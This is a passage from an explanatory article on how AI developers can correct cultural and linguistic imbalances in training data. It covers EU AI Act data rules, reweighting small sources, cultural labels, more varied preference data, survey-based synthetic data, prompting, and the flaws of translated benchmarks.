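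The requirement doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 10. According to the updated timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

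Even then, Article 10 will do little about the imbalance in web corpora. It covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot that describes weddings isn't one. It requires data to suit the system's intended purpose and represent the people it will be used on. A hiring tool for Portugal would need data that represent applicants in Portugal, but the article wouldn't require more text from Angola.

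Checking whether a dataset represents a minority also requires knowing which people in the data belong to that minority, and privacy law often prevents this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which should make such checks easier.

Makers of general-purpose models have a different duty under the Act, to publish a summary of their training data. This duty began in August 2025 for new models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. The number should rise, because the EU could not impose fines until August 2026 and models released before the duty began have until August 2027. But a company whose sources are 90% English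 can comply by listing them honestly. The summaries would be progress because they would let outsiders measure the imbalance, though they would not oblige anyone to reduce it.

### What new data can and can't repair

New data work best where the model lacks information. If no page in the training data mentions a wedding custom, a few hundred good descriptions give the model something to learn. Te Hiku built a useful tool with 310 hours of speech.

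They are much less effective against hostile or ignorant descriptions that are already in the corpus. Take the country with 24 documents again, and suppose that the 18 by visitors all call its weddings primitive. If local people write 12 new documents about the country, the visitors' share falls from 75% to 50%. That is a large change for little work. To bring it down to 10%, however, they would have to write 156 documents:

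$$\frac{18}{24+156}=10\%$$

The corpus starts with only 1,000 documents, and the country has 2% of the world's people. Adding 156 documents by its people would raise their share of the corpus to 14%, seven times their share of the population, and the 18 insults would still be there. Removing or labelling the insults would take less writing, but somebody would have to judge which documents are prejudiced, and blunt filters such as C4's list of forbidden words can do that very badly.

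New documents can also contain prejudice. If only the men of a village have time to volunteer, a dataset made by villagers may still describe the women from the men's point of view. A mission statement like the one Jo and Gebru recommend would help if it named the groups within the community and the collectors checked who had taken part.

Collection also can't recover a record that nobody made. Interviewers in Haiti today can ask what families remember hearing about the revolution, and the answers would be valuable. But they would show how people in the 2020s understand the 1790s, and couldn't replace the testimony of the former slaves who fought. Interviewers can still collect firsthand accounts of more recent events, but someone who married in 1955 at the age of 20 is now 91, so an interviewer who wants a description of the wedding dress needs to ask soon.

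## Correcting the balance during training

Collecting new accounts takes years, but developers can change how they use the data they already have. The right remedy depends on why a model misrepresents a society. A model has missing knowledge if its corpus contains almost nothing about red wedding dresses. It has unused knowledge if it can describe a red wedding dress when asked but never mentions one otherwise. It has inherited prejudice if most of its training data about such weddings came from people who sneered at them. A remedy for one fault may do nothing for the others, or make them worse.

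### Reading small sources more often

Reweighting means sampling some sources more often during training, and others less often, than their size would dictate. Under the usual rule, the training program samples a source of size $n_i$ with probability

$$q_i=\frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, every source keeps its natural share, and if $\alpha$ is 0, all sources get equal shares. This is the same calculation as the temperature setting in the wedding example, with $\alpha=1/T$, but it changes the probabilities of sources instead of words.

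Suppose a developer has sources of 900, 90 and 10 units of text, and enough computing power to train on 1,000 units:

| Size of source | Natural share | Share at α = 0.7 | Share at α = 0.3 | Times read at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90.0% | 80.5% | 56.8% | 0.6 |
| 90 | 9.0% | 16.1% | 28.5% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% | 14.7 |

At 0.3, the smallest source supplies about 15% of the training text instead of 1%. But it still contains only 10 units, so the model trains on each about 15 times, while over a third of the largest source goes unused.

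The choice of $\alpha$ matters, and published values aren't always right. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) gives 0.3 for XLM-R, a model covering 100 languages. According to *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), the developers actually used 0.7.

Heavy repetition can lead a model to memorise passages word for word. This lowers its training penalty but doesn't help it write anything new in the language, and it may expose private details. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) studied this with mC4, in which English has 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 cuts that ratio to about 31, but a model trained on a trillion tokens then goes through the text in the smallest languages over 100 times. The problem was worse in larger models. With heavy reweighting, the smallest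 of three models showed no obvious problem in Yoruba, while the largest got noticeably worse at Yoruba text it hadn't seen.

Chung and colleagues proposed capping the number of times each source is repeated and splitting the rest of the budget as evenly as possible. In the example, with a cap of four, the smallest source would supply 40 units, the middle one 360 and the largest 600. The cap prevents most of the memorisation but leaves the smallest source with 4% of the training text instead of 15%. Models trained this way consistently did better than models trained with the usual rule on a question-answering test in nine languages.

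Repeating a small source also repeats its errors. In one version of mC4, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) may have seen the effect of such errors in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, adding more of them barely affected those already there. When the researchers instead set $\alpha$ to about 0.3, the models' average penalty on new text in the earlier languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute the rise to noisy text in the smallest languages and the shrinking share of the larger ones.

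Reweighting also seemed to lower English test scores by 5.5 to 7.5 points, although English made up 40% of the text with or without it. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English had benefited from related languages such as German, whose share of the text fell. That can't be the full explanation, because the models trained on 25 languages predicted English text equally well with and without reweighting.

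Foroutan and colleagues' most useful result is that adding English did no harm to other languages as long as the amount of text in those languages stayed the same. How well a model learns a small language apparently depends more on having enough good text than on the language's share of the data, so $R$ can be a poor guide. They advise developers to enlarge and clean small corpora before putting much effort into rebalancing. However, their models were small, and they didn't study post-training.

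Many developers rebalance only a little, or not at all. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes reweighting training data for eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, which cut the share of English from 94.3% to 89.7%. The researchers chose the lower figure to match Meta's Llama 2. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that both the usual rule and the cap helped smaller languages and hurt large ones. The Gamayun model's developers dropped both because they were "more concerned with the high-resource languages". Developers who put small languages first can reach the opposite decision. For a speech recogniser covering more than 1,600 languages, *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports that keeping the natural proportions was by far the worst option for languages with little data.

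Reweighting can fill gaps in a model's knowledge only if the corpus contains the missing information. It also requires labels that identify the group each text or recording comes from. Software can sort text by language, and *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) applies the same formula to recordings of Chinese dialects. But few corpora record who wrote each page, so a developer can't easily give more weight to English written in Nigeria.

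Without such labels, reweighting does not change inherited prejudice. In the earlier example, visitors wrote 18 of the 24 documents about a country. Training on all 24 fifteen times would leave the visitors' share at 75%. With author labels, training on the 6 local documents three times each would cut that share to 50%, the same effect as collecting 12 new local documents.

### Labelling the culture in the data

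Sahu and colleagues, who measured how little cultural content post-training data contain, also tested two ways of using their cultural labels in training. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages and combined these with the rest of their instruction data, for a total of 3.1 million examples. In one test, they took a small model that its developers had already fine-tuned and trained it further on only the 15% of examples with a cultural label. In the other, they trained a base model on all the examples, adding markers that named features such as the type of culture and the place. They removed many of the markers at random so that the model would learn to supply them itself before answering.

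The changes below are in percentage points. The marker results are relative to the same base model trained without markers:

| Test | What it measures | With markers | Cultural part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country | +8.0 | +0.2 |
| BLEnD | Everyday knowledge about different places, such as food and holidays | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| BBQ | Answering questions about people without relying on stereotypes | +6.0 | 0.0 |
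| Global MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many languages | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| MGSM | School mathematics problems in several languages | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Markers add no facts about any society, which fits the slight fall on BLEnD. They seem mainly to help a model apply knowledge it has learned but would otherwise not use. The gain on BBQ suggests that they may also reduce the model's use of stereotypes, but the model with markers still scored only 47.3% on BBQ, compared with 67.0% for the ready-made model in the other test.

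The experiment can't show that the cultural labels caused the gains, because the markers also named each example's subject, task and language. The two columns also don't show that markers are better than selection, because the tests began with different models. Selection may have done poorly because much of the "cultural" part was translated, so it repeated the same content in 67 languages. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with data that people had gathered specifically for its cultural content.

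### More training in one language

More text in a society's language ought to help a model that lacks knowledge about that society. Jian and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 2 that another team had trained further on English mixed with Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. They gave these versions and the original model the same instruction training, then compared how well each simulated survey answers from 12 countries.

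Average accuracy rose slightly for all six languages. The Arabic score rose by about 1.6% of its original value, or roughly 0.01. By comparison, the best and worst of the nine models in the main study were 0.20 apart. The change also varied by country, from a rise of 3.4% in Morocco to a fall of 1.2% in Jordan. A single Arabic corpus covers many societies, and the text probably came disproportionately from some of them.

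The instruction training may also have hidden part of the benefit. Its example answers came from GPT-4, so every version ended its training by learning to imitate the same American model.

### Asking people in more countries

Preference data records which answers people like better. Training on it mostly helps when a model has knowledge it doesn't use, because the training changes which of its possible answers the model gives.

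Who chooses the preferred answers could matter a great deal. Jian and colleagues trained five models on a preference dataset from Anthropic, using either the original human labels or labels from a GPT model. Most of the resulting models simulated the 59 countries no better than before. Human labels usually preserved accuracy at least as well as machine labels, but neither kind reliably narrowed the gaps between countries. The human labels came from 115 people comparing answers in English, so the result is weak evidence of what labels from Iraq or Jordan would do.

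In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much wider group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so developers can see who preferred which answers. But participants had to speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Coverage of individual countries is also thin. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to train separate reward models for seven countries, only one of which, South Africa, is in Africa.

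*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that recruiting more people can't reveal a preference if none of the answers they choose between reflects it. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want an answer that draws on religious faith. If every answer on offer is secular, the data won't record that preference.

The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India answers that they had deliberately varied, and compared people's choices with what 21 models wrote for the same prompts. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one just 15% of the time on average. That is what one would expect if about 4% of the model's answers were traditional:

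$$1-0.96^4\approx0.15$$

Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the 15% rose to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values. When they trained on ordinary sets of answers, even those from PRISM's 21 models, GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original only about half the time, no better than chance. With the varied sets, the figure was roughly 70–90%. The models could evidently express the other values but didn't by default. GPT-4o had also picked the preferred answers for training, so the test shows that a model can learn a preference GPT-4o recognises, but not that people would like the results.

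The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. The dataset has far more data per country than PRISM but covers far fewer countries.

### Turning surveys into training data

Synthetic data offer a cheaper way to cover more places. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries and had it invent situations in which each person's values would matter. If a respondent put family above leisure, for example, the model might invent someone torn between a holiday and a parent's birthday. It would then write a preferred reply recommending the birthday and another recommending the holiday. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English.

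The researchers used them to train separate versions of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested each version on 900 dilemmas and compared its answers with national scores from GLOBE, a separate study of culture. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India).

People also noticed a difference when asked which reply was more typical of their country's values. Indians and Japanese chose the trained model's reply over the original's in just over 70% of cases. Brazilians chose it in 58%, which could be chance. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in everyday use, because the researchers picked the prompts on which the models' scores were furthest apart.

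Much of the improvement came from the human survey answers. When Agarwal and colleagues gave the language model invented personas instead, the error for India fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of survey-based data. The method also differs from the loops that cause model collapse because each example starts from something a person told an interviewer.

After training, however, the five national versions kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries, while a different training method kept 30%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from all five versions moving away from the original model's tendencies in the same way. Scoring the Indian version against Japan could test this.

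Survey data can supply missing knowledge about what people value, but they don't remove prejudice and may add to it. When a respondent said men have more right to a job than women, the language model wrote replies defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues did this deliberately and left others to decide what a model should match. On gender equality, the training changed the models very little on average, perhaps because their earlier safety training limited its effect.

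### Asking a model to answer from within a culture

Prompting requires no training. A developer can tell a model where the user lives, write to it in the local language, or include facts about the society in the prompt. The first two methods depend on knowledge the model already has, because prompting doesn't change what the model has learned.

In the PLURAL tests, naming the country reduced the error by only 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Even when the prompt gave the country's GLOBE scores, the model often did no better. By contrast, Jian and colleagues found that adding related survey results to the prompt made most models more accurate. But their models had to predict answers to other survey questions, while the PLURAL tests asked for decisions about dilemmas. Models may be better at using data about a society to predict survey answers than to give advice.

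When Jian and colleagues prompted eight models in local languages (Chinese, Arabic or Spanish), accuracy generally rose, but it fell for the Llama 3 models in Arabic-speaking countries. In four of the eight models, the gains went mainly to certain language groups, so the inequality shifted without shrinking. The language a model reasons in can also affect the range of its answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

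A model's assumptions can also spoil the search for useful facts. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B simulated how much Mexicans trust people of other nationalities. Giving it survey results from a simple keyword search brought its answers closer to the real ones. But when the model first expanded the question in its own words, the search results led it back towards its original mistake.

Biderman and colleagues recall that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when asked for a chief executive. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's associations. Biderman and colleagues would rather developers watch for such biases during training and change the mix of data when one starts to appear. Of the methods discussed here, this comes closest to treating inherited prejudice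 at its source, but it works only for biases that somebody has thought to measure.

### When the test is wrong

The choice of benchmark can make any of these corrections look better or worse than it is. Many tests in smaller languages are translated from English and still reflect the concerns of their original authors. For example, an American test might ask what colour a bride's dress usually is and count "white" as the correct answer. If that question were translated for a country where brides wear red, a model that gave the right answer for that country would be marked wrong.

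Translated tests also favour models that treat every language as a version of English. Translated training text has the same stiff phrasing and foreign subjects as a translated test, so a model trained on it could improve its score without learning anything about the people who speak the language. Chung and colleagues tried to avoid translated tests for this reason. They used TyDi QA, a question-answering test with questions that native speakers wrote from scratch in each language. They still reported results on several translated tests because other researchers use them so widely.

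Tests of culture don't measure a single ability, either. Markers raised the score on NormAd by 8 points and lowered it on BLEnD by 1, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could have judged the method a success or a failure, depending on the test. Overall scores can also conceal gaps that appear in the results for subgroups, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes of MPTA, a benchmark that builds detailed personas from survey records.

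The benchmark may also come from an unrepresentative group. GLOBE's national scores are based on about 17,300 middle managers, so a model that matches the scores for India matches Indian managers, who are not very typical of a country with many farmers. Software then has to score the model's answers. The PLURAL tests used GPT-5 Mini, which may itself misjudge what counts as deference or ambition.

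Orlowski and colleagues recommend adding feedback from culturally varied users and ethnographic studies, in which researchers watch how people use a model in their daily lives. The researchers might notice that a model's wedding advice offends the groom's grandmother, which no multiple-choice test would reveal. But such a study would take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.
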